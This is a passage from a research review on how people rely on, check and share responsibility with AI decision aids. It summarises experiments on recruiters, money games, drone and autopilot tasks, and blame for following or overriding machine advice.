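If half of all candidates are good, the odds that a candidate with a score of *s* is good are *s*/(1 − *s*), raised to the power *a* − 1. With a score of 0.8, a cost of 0.1 and *a* = 2, the odds are 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%, and the recruiter investigates. If *a* is 3 instead, the odds are 16 to 1, or 94%, and the recruiter hires the candidate without investigating.

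A moderately good AI can lead to more mistakes than either a worse or a better one. At the same cost, an AI with *a* = 2 would be right 75% of the time if nobody checked it. The recruiter investigates 80% of its candidates, and 1% of the final decisions are wrong. An AI with *a* = 3 would be right 87.5% of the time unchecked, but the recruiter investigates only 41% of the candidates, and 1.6% of the final decisions are wrong. An AI with *a* = 5 would be right 97% of the time unchecked. The recruiter investigates about 10% of the candidates, and the error rate falls to 0.7%.

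In this model, moving from the first AI to the second adds 0.6 percentage points of wrong decisions but saves the recruiter the work of investigating about 39% of candidates. The recruiter is not being careless by investigating less, because the saved work outweighs the added errors for the recruiter, but the employer, who sees only the decisions, is worse off.

The model has no separate variable for felt responsibility, but responsibility could affect how much a person values a right decision, as in the circuit-board example with 1,000 boards. If a recruiter who felt less responsible valued a right decision half as much, that recruiter would investigate 60% of candidates with the 75% AI instead of 80%. An employer who noticed only that a recruiter was investigating fewer candidates could not tell whether the recruiter cared less or trusted the AI more.

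The model also assumes that investigation always gives the right answer. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this is a simplification and argues that the same tension would remain without it. But if people are often wrong even when they try, extra effort may do little good and may lead them to overrule an AI that was right.

### The experiment with 181 recruiters

Dell'Acqua tested the model by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each. They had to pick candidates for interview by mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

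Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with one of three versions, called "bad", "good" and "perfect", and told those with AI how accurate it was. Recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback. The main results cover the next 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI the recruiter had | Accuracy of the AI alone | How often recruiters followed it | Accuracy of recruiters' decisions | Seconds per application |
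|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| Bad | 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| Good | 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Perfect | over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

(The figures for recruiters with AI combine the average for the group without AI with Dell'Acqua's estimates of each version's effect.)

Recruiters with the good AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than recruiters with the bad AI, and followed it more often. This is the result behind the phrase "falling asleep at the wheel". But recruiters with the good AI spent about as long as recruiters with no AI (the 1.4-second difference was not significant). Most of the 11-second difference arose because the bad AI made people work longer. Recruiters in all groups clicked to reveal more of an application about equally often. The experiment therefore shows that people work less with a better AI than with a worse one,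 but not that a good AI makes them work less than they would by themselves.

The difference in accuracy is less certain. Recruiters' share of right decisions was one percentage point higher with the bad AI than with the good one, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = .52). The bad AI had a clearer advantage on a ten-point measure that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, but that difference was only close to the usual threshold for significance.

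Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from these figures, that the recruiters relied on the AI too little. The good AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, but recruiters who used it were right only about 74% of the time because they sometimes overruled it. On this reading, an employer who wanted accurate predictions would do better to take the recruiters out of the task. The results for the perfect AI support this conclusion even more strongly. Recruiters ignored it about 15% of the time, although Dell'Acqua had told them that it was almost always correct.

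If Collins is right, recruiters who followed the good AI were seldom overrelying on it. Recruiters working without AI were right 72% of the time, while the good AI was right 85% of the time, so for most of them, rereading the application was a poor way to correct the AI. Putting in less effort was probably the better response. The argument is weaker where people have information that the AI lacks, or where checking is reliable, as when a pilot reads an accurate gauge.

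Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. Besides giving different accuracy percentages for the two AIs, the instructions said that the good AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the bad one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Recruiters may have responded to the words, the percentages or both. Collins is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

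### AI teammates in recent experiments

Recent experiments with AI teammates do not consistently find loafing. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams controlled a simulated craft, with separate members in charge of yaw, pitch and thrust. Participants made significantly more control movements when their team included an AI agent than when all members were human, even though the agent acted about as often as a person would. The researchers interpret this as an attempt to make up for what people saw as the agent's shortcomings, which resembles social compensation in human groups. The extra movements disrupted coordination and made the teams perform worse.

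People may also make less effort with an AI partner than with a human one because they distrust the AI. Dell'Acqua cites an earlier video game experiment by Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski as evidence of this. Such people are loafing but not over-relying, and a measure of effort alone would not distinguish the two.

A third experiment varied how much an AI agent seemed to belong to the group. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 18 pairs held discussions on video calls with a talking AI agent that could contribute its own views and subtly try to persuade them. In one arrangement, the agent sat at a virtual table with the two people and could speak at any time. In another, it was not in the shared space, and each person had to consult it privately.

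Johnson and colleagues found that pairs evaluated the agent more critically when it was at the table than when people consulted it in private. In private, people used it to support their own arguments and didn't notice its attempts at persuasion. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people check less when a machine seems more like a partner. The agent at the table did gain some influence, however, because politeness pushed people to engage with it. The result is only indirect evidence about diffusion, because the arrangements also differed in how much control people had over the agent, and at the table a second person was present to challenge what it said. Still, it suggests that treating a machine as a member of the group need not make people less critical of it.

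*Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) gives a reason to expect people to hand more work to an AI than to a colleague. Handing work to an AI avoids the risk of damaging a relationship or a reputation. This would increase delegation even if people felt just as responsible for the result.

### What effort can reveal about responsibility

Many things lower people's effort, so its overall level is weak evidence about responsibility. Changes from one case to the next are more informative. *Collaborating with AI Agents* cites experiments by Agarwal and colleagues and by Fügener and colleagues in which people made less effort when an AI's predictions were confident. An AI shares the job just as much when it is 60% sure as when it is 99% sure, so sharing alone can't explain this difference. Nor could it explain the difference between more and less reliable human partners in double checks.

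Comparing people who use the same aid would give stronger evidence. Dell'Acqua's recruiters rated the statement "I felt personally responsible for candidates' callback decisions", but the paper does not report their answers. Recruiters with the good AI all had the same partner with the same stated accuracy, so if those who felt less responsible had also spent less time on each application, differences in the AI could not explain the link. It still wouldn't be clear whether the lower sense of responsibility came before the lower effort, because recruiters gave their ratings after they had finished the work.

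## Experiments on how responsible people feel when a machine shares the decision

Several experiments have measured how responsible people feel when a machine shares a decision, and some of the results seem to conflict. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the experiments compare. To test diffusion of responsibility, researchers have to compare people who decide alone with people who have a machine partner. Many studies instead compare machine partners with human ones, which tests only whether people feel more responsible beside a machine than beside a colleague.

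Suppose people rate their responsibility at 90 out of 100 when they decide alone, 75 with a machine and 60 with a colleague. Sharing the decision with a machine has then lowered felt responsibility by 15 points. A researcher who compared only the machine and the colleague would find that people feel more responsible with a machine than with a colleague, and might wrongly conclude that responsibility doesn't diffuse to machines.

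Researchers can also give every participant a machine and vary how much it decides. Such an experiment can show whether people feel less responsible when the machine decides more, but not whether they feel less responsible with a machine than without one.

### A money game played alone, with a person or with a computer

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, made both comparisons in one experiment with 399 people, most of them students. They used a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money and the recipient has to accept the decision. Players who decided alone could choose a fair split, which paid both people €10, or a selfish one, which paid the player €12 and the recipient €2. In the other two versions, two deciders chose separately, and the selfish split went ahead only if both chose it. The second decider was another person in one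 version and a computer in the other. (A third person collected the computer's share but had no say.)

Before they learned the outcome, deciders rated from 0 to 100 how responsible they would be if the selfish split went ahead. People deciding alone rated themselves 14 points higher than people with a human partner. People with a computer partner rated themselves about two points lower than those with a human partner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This puts them about 16 points below people deciding alone. Kirchkamp and Strobel did not test this 16-point gap in their main analysis, but chance is unlikely to explain it, because each version had about 61 deciders and the slightly smaller 14-point gap was highly significant.

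The phrase "no treatment effect on perceived responsibility" in the paper's abstract refers to the comparison between human and computer partners. Readers who take it as a finding about diffusion would miss the 16-point drop.

Trust in the machine's ability can't easily explain the drop. The computer chose the selfish split as often as a human decider from an earlier session had, and participants knew this, so they had no reason to think it wiser than a person. The drop also didn't depend on how much responsibility people gave their partner. Deciders rated their partner's responsibility separately and gave a computer 15 points less than a human, yet they felt no more responsible themselves when the partner was a computer.

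The game resembles inspecting circuit boards after a robot has inspected them, because either party can prevent a bad outcome. People felt less responsible even though they could have guaranteed a fair split by choosing it. Part of this drop may be accurate, because a selfish choice made alone always takes effect, whereas a shared one takes effect only if the partner also chooses selfishly. People also couldn't check the computer's choice, since they never saw it before making their own.

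The lower ratings did not come with a clear change in behaviour. Selfish choices were rarest among people deciding alone, more common with a computer and most common with another person, but none of these differences was significant. The groups also did not differ significantly in how guilty they expected to feel about a selfish outcome.

### Imagined mistakes with an AI colleague

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) compared AI partners with human ones in four studies with 1,801 people in total. The studies had no condition in which people worked alone, and participants did no actual work. In Study 1, 302 people imagined that they approved bank loans in a team with either an AI system or a colleague. They then read that customers had complained of discrimination and that an audit had found their team responsible, but not which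 member had made the mistake. Participants rated their own responsibility on a slider from 0 ("I am not responsible") to 100 ("I am responsible"). The average rating was 47.81 with an AI partner and 40.81 with a human one.

The other three studies found gaps of 9 to 14 points in the same direction. The gap appeared both when participants imagined themselves in the team and when they judged another employee. It was similar for a serious mistake (falsifying clients' financial information) and a minor one (putting wrong file numbers on applications).

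These results are compatible with diffusion. People who imagined themselves with an AI partner kept between 48 and 59 of the 100 points on average and gave the AI the other 41 to 52. This was less than they gave a colleague but still a large share, whereas someone working alone would have had no partner to give points to.

The slider, like the 100 points in Forsyth and colleagues' study of groups, recorded how people divided responsibility but not how much of it they felt. Suppose someone would rate their own responsibility at 50 and their partner's at 60 when working with a human, but at 45 and 30 when working with an AI. They would feel less responsible with the AI, but their share of the total would rise from 45% to 60%. Kirchkamp and Strobel, who used separate ratings, found that people felt about equally responsible with either partner but held the computer less responsible than the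 human. On a single slider, those ratings would probably look like extra responsibility for the person. The results of the two experiments may therefore be more consistent than they first appear.

Nyilasy and colleagues propose that people take more responsibility when they work with an AI because they think it lacks autonomy. A bank's AI works within instructions and limits that others have set, while an employee can question or overrule a decision. In Study 2, participants used sliders to compare the autonomy of the two team members, and rated the human as much more autonomous than the AI. In a mediation analysis, perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point difference in responsibility. The researchers also tested two other explanations. People with an AI partner did not feel a significantly greater threat to their self-worth. They thought the AI had less of a mind than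 a colleague, but this did not explain how they divided responsibility.

The evidence that autonomy is the cause is only correlational. Participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, on the same kind of slider, so they may have adjusted one answer to fit the other. An experiment could vary the AI's authority. If autonomy is the cause, people should take less responsibility when working with an AI agent that can approve loans by itself than with a system that only recommends.

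Seeing a machine as capable is different from seeing it as free to choose. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes a game in which it was unclear whether a person or their robot partner had caused the outcome. Participants who credited the robot with more ability, for example in memory and planning, held it less responsible, perhaps because they assumed a capable partner was not at fault. A worker who thinks highly of an aid might therefore blame themselves more when something goes wrong, whereas we'd expect them to blame themselves less if people hand more responsibility to better partners.

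Reactions to imagined mistakes are a poor guide to how responsible people feel while working. Participants didn't approve any loans, so they had no memory of reading an application carefully or skimming it. They also risked nothing by accepting responsibility, whereas a real loan officer might lose their job. A general tendency to give socially desirable answers did not explain the result in Study 1, but the questionnaire measuring it had only four items and wasn't very reliable. Most importantly, participants judged responsibility after learning about a mistake, and people can accept responsibility in hindsight without having felt much of it when checking would have helped.

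Nyilasy and colleagues adapted some of their questions from a 2004 study by Pamela Hinds, Teresa Roberts and Hank Jones on responsibility among human and robot co-workers.

### How much choice the machine leaves

Faas and colleagues gave all 274 participants an AI and varied how much it left them to decide. Participants watched ten videos from a delivery drone. In each video, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. In one group, the AI left all six actions available. In the others, it greyed out some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The AI always left the right action available in the first nine videos, but in the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their moral responsibility on a seven-point scale.

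Participants with only one permitted action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from each other. If felt responsibility fell steadily as the machine's share of the decision grew, it should already have dropped when the AI ruled out four of the six actions. The sample was large enough to detect medium-sized differences, but perhaps not small ones.

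Nobody in any group could have prevented the final crash. Participants with two actions presumably didn't know this and may have thought the other action would have saved the drone. An apparent choice between two actions therefore made people feel about as responsible as an apparent choice among six.

Participants who had only one available action also saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, and felt they had known less about the situation. Philosophers usually treat causing an outcome and understanding the situation as conditions for moral responsibility, so these participants were judging themselves by similar criteria. Their low responsibility ratings seem more like a fair judgment that they had no choice than a bias.

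It isn't clear whether participants who felt less responsible held the AI more responsible. According to the abstract, judgements of the AI's responsibility did not differ between groups, but the results section includes a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions. Ratings of the AI's developer did not differ significantly.

The experiment did not test overreliance. In the first nine videos, the AI was right to rule out the actions it did, and in the last one, even a careful overseer could not have found a better action. A participant with one permitted action could still reject it, but doing so would not have saved the drone. Across all groups, participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions.

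Most decision aids let people disagree, so they are closer to the AI that left people two actions to choose from than to the one that left only one. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect people to feel much less responsible with an ordinary recommendation than with a less restrictive aid. It can't be used to determine whether people would have felt more responsible with no AI at all.

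### Sense of agency and judged time intervals

Other researchers have measured the sense of agency, the experience of causing and controlling an outcome through one's own action. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) describes two main ways to do this. Researchers can ask people directly how much control they felt, or ask them to judge time.

The second method uses an effect called intentional binding. When a person deliberately presses a key and a tone follows, the press and the tone seem closer together in time than they really were. When the movement is involuntary, the interval seems longer than it was. In the original version, participants reported where a moving clock hand was at the time of the action and of the tone. In a simpler version, they estimate the interval directly. Researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger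 sense of agency. Participants don't have to describe their own feelings, so they have less opportunity to give an answer that makes them look good.

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) applied this method to a simulated autopilot. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, with no particular flying expertise, watched an aircraft follow its route. When another aircraft got in the way, the system detected the conflict and the aircraft had to change course. The researchers divided the course change into choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to carry it out. Automation did either none of these steps, only the first, the first two or all three.

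After a delay of 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message reported whether the conflict was over, and participants estimated the delay. Their estimates grew longer with each additional step the system took over, which suggests a weaker sense of agency, but at the shortest delay the level of automation made no significant difference. At the end of each block, participants rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3, and these ratings also fell with each additional step.

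The button press was the same at the three lower levels of automation, so the final movement can't explain the difference between them. At the highest level, participants pressed nothing and judged the time from a light and a sound, which makes that comparison harder to interpret. The system detected conflicts even at the lowest level, so nobody worked without automation.

For each person, the two measures of agency were closely related across the four levels of automation, with an average correlation of −0.84. This is only weak evidence that they measure the same feeling, because any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly across four points.

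The gradual fall in agency differs from the sudden drop in responsibility that Faas and colleagues found, but the two experiments removed different things. Faas and colleagues' AI removed options while leaving most participants a choice. Berberian and colleagues' system took over the whole choice at the first step of automation, and further steps removed only the work of carrying it out. Ratings fell in both experiments when people lost the choice. The further fall with the autopilot suggests that people's sense of agency also depends on how much they physically do.

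Losing a choice to another person has a similar effect. In *Only giving orders?*, participants judged the time between their action and its result to be longer when another participant ordered the action than when they chose it freely. Some of the actions gave somebody a shock. The person giving the orders had no special authority, and the two participants swapped roles during the experiment.

### Acting beside another agent

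People can also feel less in control when they make the whole choice themselves but somebody else could have acted instead. In *Beyond self-serving bias*, Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2017) had participants take actions with more or less negative outcomes, sometimes with another person who could have acted in their place. In those cases, participants reported a weaker sense of agency, even though it was always obvious who had caused the outcome.

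The researchers also recorded participants' electrical brain activity. The feedback-related negativity, a brain response to news of an outcome, was smaller when another person could have acted. The researchers interpret this as reduced monitoring of outcomes. If they are right, people with a partner pay less attention to how their actions turn out and may be slower to learn from mistakes. But monitoring the result of an action is different from checking information before acting, and the partner in this experiment was human.

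A follow-up by Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2018), *Losing Control in Social Situations*, used a game in which participants pressed a button to stop an inflating balloon before it burst. They lost a few points if they stopped it and many more if it burst. In some rounds, participants believed that another player could stop the balloon for them, but the researchers had programmed that player's behaviour. Participants then rated how much control they felt over the number of points they had lost. The researchers analysed only rounds in which the participant had stopped the balloon.

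Again, people felt less control when they believed that another player could act. *Losing Control in Social Situations* reports that the drop did not depend on how many points they had lost, so people were not simply blaming the other player for bad results. The researchers suggest that thinking about what the other player might do makes it harder to decide when to act, which weakens the sense of control. If so, a person could lose some sense of control without handing any responsibility to anyone else.

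In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020) replaced the other player with Cozmo, a small wheeled robot that could tap a cube to stop the balloon. Cozmo was asleep in half of the blocks, so the experiment could test for diffusion by comparing playing alone with playing alongside the robot. When the 30 participants stopped the balloon themselves, they rated their control at 6.50 out of 8 while playing alone and 6.23 while Cozmo was awake, a small drop of about 4% of the scale. A pilot study with 18 people, which Ciardo, De Tommaso and colleagues describe in *Reduced Sense of Agency in Human-Robot interaction*, had found almost the same drop.

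A second experiment, with 30 other people, replaced the robot with an old air pump that sometimes broke down before the balloon burst. Like Cozmo, the pump could save the participant's points, but by breaking down rather than by acting. Participants rated their control at 5.72 with the old pump and 5.82 with a new one that never failed, which was not a significant difference. In a third experiment, with 26 people in the analysis, ratings of control fell by similar amounts beside the robot and beside a human.

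Ciardo and colleagues conclude that people feel less in control only beside something they see as acting intentionally. That would fit the idea that responsibility can diffuse only if a worker regards a machine as a partner rather than as equipment. But the evidence is not strong. Ratings of control dropped by 0.27 points with the robot and 0.10 with the pump, and the researchers did not test whether the two drops differed. Participants also gave lower ratings throughout the pump experiment, perhaps because a faulty pump made the set-up seem unreliable.

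Judged time intervals don't always match ratings of control. In *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency*, participants did a timing task alone and with iCub, a humanoid robot. Intentional binding was about as strong with the robot as without it, so this measure alone would indicate no loss of agency. Participants even showed binding for actions the robot performed. The task required less decision-making than the balloon game, so it may have given people little reason to think about what the robot would do.

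### Agency as a substitute for responsibility

Many of these researchers link a weaker sense of agency to diffusion of responsibility. Ciardo and colleagues cite a proposal that it plays a critical role in this diffusion, and *Social Agency as a continuum* suggests it may underlie both the bystander effect and social loafing. The link is plausible because people who feel they didn't control an outcome have a reason to feel less responsible for it. But neither Berberian and colleagues nor Ciardo and colleagues asked participants how responsible they felt.

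People can feel responsible for an outcome without feeling in control of what produces it. An airline captain may feel no control over a turn that the autopilot makes and still feel wholly responsible for the passengers. Supervising automation often requires this combination. People may also feel more control without feeling more responsible. In an experiment by Coyle and colleagues that Limerick and colleagues describe, people showed stronger binding when they triggered a beep by tapping their own arm than by pressing a key, but they probably did not feel more responsible for the beep.

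Judged intervals are especially unsuited to studying omission errors because the method requires an action and an outcome, and a radiologist who overlooks an unmarked tumour has taken no action to time. Ratings of control can cover such cases. In Ciardo and colleagues' first experiment, participants felt less control in the robot's presence when they had acted successfully, but not significantly less when they let the balloon burst. The balloon burst in fewer rounds, so a small effect in those rounds would have been harder to detect.

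Faas and colleagues offer the best reason to expect felt control and felt responsibility to move together, since they found that people with no real choice rated both their responsibility and their causal role lower. An observer would also agree that people in that situation had little of either. When people keep the final decision, we can't tell from a small drop in felt control whether they feel less responsible.

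### Why the results differ

In Cymek and colleagues' experiment, people who inspected circuit boards with a robot did not report feeling less responsible than people who worked alone. But in Kirchkamp and Strobel's experiment, people who made decisions with a computer felt about 16 points less responsible. Both experiments compared people with and without a machine, so the type of comparison can't explain why the results differ.

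Having the final say may matter, since an inspector could overrule the robot, while a decider in the money game chose without knowing what the computer would do. The inspectors were also asked to rate their responsibility for the task, whereas the deciders rated theirs for a selfish outcome. Finally, the inspection experiment was much smaller, so it was less likely to detect a drop in responsibility.

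If having the final say is the main reason, most decision aids should have little effect on how responsible people feel, because the person still decides last. If the wording of the question is the reason, an inspector might feel responsible for inspecting but still feel that the robot is partly at fault when a defective board gets through. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people how responsible they feel for the work and for its outcome, both in tasks where they have the final say and in tasks where they don't.

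People may also answer differently when outcomes are real rather than imagined. In *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain*, people who acted alone, in pairs or in groups rated themselves more responsible after good outcomes than after bad ones. Someone who merely imagines a discriminatory loan decision has less to lose than a loan officer facing an audit, and may accept responsibility more readily. This could partly explain why Nyilasy and colleagues found that people took more responsibility with an AI than with a colleague, while Kirchkamp and Strobel, whose participants played for real money, found no such difference. The single slider could also have contributed. Repeating the loan scenario with separate ratings for each partner, and with a group who imagined working alone, would help to explain the conflicting results.

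People's choices in the balloon game did not closely follow how much control they felt. In the first robot experiment, participants who stopped the balloon did so at about the same size whether Cozmo was awake or asleep, although they felt less in control when it was awake. In the third, participants let the robot stop the balloon in 44% of shared rounds and the human in 37%, although their sense of control fell by similar amounts with both. They lost no points when the other player acted, so waiting was often worthwhile, and they may have minded leaving the loss to a robot less than leaving it to a person.

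## Who gets blamed when someone follows or overrides a machine's advice

People may follow a machine's advice because they expect doing so to protect them from blame. A doctor might think a scan recommended by a computer is unnecessary but order it anyway, because skipping the scan and missing a tumour would be hard to explain in court. This doctor may still feel fully responsible for the patient. The motive depends on how the doctor expects other people to react, so it does not require diffusion of responsibility.

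Fear of blame could also explain strong automation bias, in which people follow advice despite knowing of evidence against it. They may do so if they think others would forgive a mistake that the machine made too. Diffusion of responsibility explains this behavior poorly. Fear of blame can also reduce checking, because a doctor who will order the recommended scan whatever the patient's records show has little reason to read them.

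### The extra cost of a mistake made against advice

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this motive formally. In one example, a judge must release or jail a defendant before trial. The model assigns a loss *r* to releasing someone who commits a crime or fails to appear in court, and a loss *j* to jailing someone who would have done neither. A judge who minimizes expected loss releases a defendant if the risk of crime or failure to appear is at most *j*/(*j* + *r*), which is 25% if *r* is three times *j*.

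Suppose an algorithm has recommended jail, and a judge who wrongly releases the defendant faces an extra personal penalty, *d*, such as an audit or a public backlash. The cut-off falls to *j*/(*j* + *r* + *d*). If *d* is twice *j*, it is one in six, or about 17%. A judge who has read the file carefully, weighed everything including the recommendation, and put the risk at 20% will now jail a defendant whom they would otherwise have released, even though they mind both kinds of mistake as much as before.

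Diffusion and protection from blame lead to different predictions about when people will rely too much on an aid:

| Situation | If responsibility diffuses | If people want protection from blame |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will learn of the decision | They still check less | They rely on the aid no more than its accuracy justifies |
| Others will see the decision but never the aid's advice | They still check less | The advice offers no protection, so they have no extra reason to follow it |
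| They already have good evidence that the aid is wrong | They have little reason to follow it | They may follow it anyway |
| Someone asks how responsible they feel | Their ratings are lower than without the aid | Their ratings can stay high |

Overreliance in private decisions would not prove diffusion of responsibility, because people who trust the aid or want to save effort would also rely on it in private. McLaughlin and Spiess also suggest that people may treat a recommendation as a reference point and feel a loss more strongly after departing from it. They would feel that regret even if nobody else saw the decision.

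Bail decisions in Kentucky offer some evidence from real work. The state's courts were already using algorithms when it introduced explicit recommendations, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright considers this consistent with judges expecting less blame for a mistaken decision if the algorithm had recommended it too, but it is equally consistent with judges feeling less responsible for the mistake.

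In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that public attention also affects judges. Those seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before an election, and their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Fear of blame explains this better than a change in how responsible judges feel, which has no obvious reason to coincide with elections. But judges may simply want to look tough before an election, in which case they would detain more people even without an algorithm. If they also became more willing to follow recommendations to release people, that would be clearer evidence that they wanted protection from blame.

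### Paying to punish someone who took advice

Protection from blame is a sensible motive only if observers are more lenient towards people who follow advice. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) tested this with real money in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some first read advice to be selfish or generous, written by another participant or by GPT-4, and others read none.

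A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishing each decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent. Each evaluator judged all ten combinations of choice and advice. They knew who or what had written the advice and which option it favoured, but did not read it.

Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing a selfish choice made without advice. They spent less when the person had followed selfish advice, averaging 4.35 points if a human had written it and 4.33 if an AI had. They spent more when the person had ignored generous advice, averaging 6.21 points for human advice and 6.03 for AI advice. Following selfish advice therefore reduced punishment by about a fifth, whether the adviser was a human or an AI. The experiment was large enough that the confidence interval for selfish advice excludes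 a difference between human and AI advisers of more than about a third of a point.

Evaluators punished even generous people slightly more if they had ignored advice. They spent 2.24 points punishing those who were generous despite a human's selfish advice, compared with 1.92 for those who were generous without any advice.

Evaluators also divided responsibility on a slider from 0 (all the decision-maker's) to 100 (all the adviser's). When someone had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.79 for a human adviser and 35.74 for the AI. Evaluators therefore held people slightly more responsible when they followed an AI than when they followed a human, as Nyilasy and colleagues also found for imagined teammates. When someone had ignored the advice, the average was about 16 for both kinds of adviser. Leib and colleagues treat the slider results as exploratory, and the two-point gap was too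 small to affect punishment.

The decision-makers did not need an adviser to know that keeping all the money was selfish. Following advice might reduce blame more when the mistake is technical, as when a radiologist overlooks a faint shadow.

Handing over the whole task may bring a little leniency too. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), Feier and colleagues had 149 people in Germany solve logic puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's bonus. The agent was another person for some participants and an algorithm for others, and the algorithm was as accurate as the people in the room. Participants could then change the pay of whoever had made this choice for them by up to 40 units (€4) in either direction.

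After a bad outcome, participants gave an average of 8.53 units to someone who had relied on their own work and 12.96 to someone who had used the machine (*p* = .041). When the agent was human, the corresponding averages were 7.29 and 8.26, which was not a significant difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame onto machines more easily than onto other people.

The evidence for this is weak. The researchers did not test whether the 4.4-unit gap with machines was larger than the one-unit gap with humans. After a good outcome, participants also gave 3.2 units more to people who had used the machine, although this gap was not significant. Participants may simply have approved of using the machine, whatever the outcome.

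### Sharing credit and blame with an assistant

Other experiments ask observers to rate the person and the machine separately, so the two ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total as they do on a slider. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) gave 746 people short stories about a driver whose car had an AI assistant. The stories differed in whether the assistant was active and whether the driver crashed. Participants rated how responsible the driver and the assistant each were on a 200-point scale.

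After a crash, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant had been active, and the assistant 47 points more responsible. They still rated the driver 68 points above the assistant. When the driver avoided a crash, the active assistant's rating was 86 points higher than after a crash and about equal to the driver's. Participants were more willing to credit the assistant than to blame it, although they also described it as a tool. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated the steering wheel made no difference.

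In a follow-up with 194 people, Longin and colleagues replaced the AI with an ordinary warning device. They report that responsibility was no longer shared and that the device gained none. But the driver's responsibility rating still fell by 17 points when the device was active. This drop could be chance, given the reported *p*-value of .156, although the reported confidence interval, from about 6 to 29 points, excludes zero. The researchers did not test whether the drop differed from the 28-point drop with AI. Some of the driver's reduced blame may therefore come from having any warning system.

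How much of the work the AI does also affects whom observers hold responsible. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, asked 300 adults aged 18 to 35 to judge a legal decision that had given too little weight to mitigating information. In one version, the AI only searched and organised documents. In another, it wrote a recommendation that a human reviewer could inspect, revise or reject. In the last, it did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of the reviewer's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87 across these versions, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to 4.76.

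The fall from 5.56 to 4.44 matters most for decision aids, because the reviewer could still reject the recommendation. Observers seem to lower their ratings even when the human makes the final decision. The overseers in Faas and colleagues' drone experiment, who rated themselves, felt less responsible only when they had no real choice left. The studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but they show why observers' ratings can't replace measures of felt responsibility.

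Liu and Li changed the AI's role, the reviewer's authority and the chances to intervene all at once, so it isn't clear which lowered the ratings. Some of the drop is reasonable regardless, since a reviewer asked only to look for procedural errors had less opportunity to notice the missing information.

### Doctors in front of mock jurors

Medical experiments most directly compare following and overriding a machine's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked a representative sample of US adults to judge a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, with higher ratings implying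 less liability.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints. The average ratings in the two studies were:

| Who judged | Standard dose, as the AI advised | Standard dose, against the AI | Nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | Nonstandard dose, against the AI |
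|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The third figure for German doctors corrects a misprint, 60.07.)

Overriding the AI did not clearly protect the doctor in any of the four groups. When the advice was standard, all four groups rated doctors who rejected it between 0.5 and 1.9 points lower than doctors who accepted it. The choice mattered much less when the advice was nonstandard. US adults in 2020 slightly preferred doctors who accepted it, and the other three groups rated accepting and rejecting about equally.

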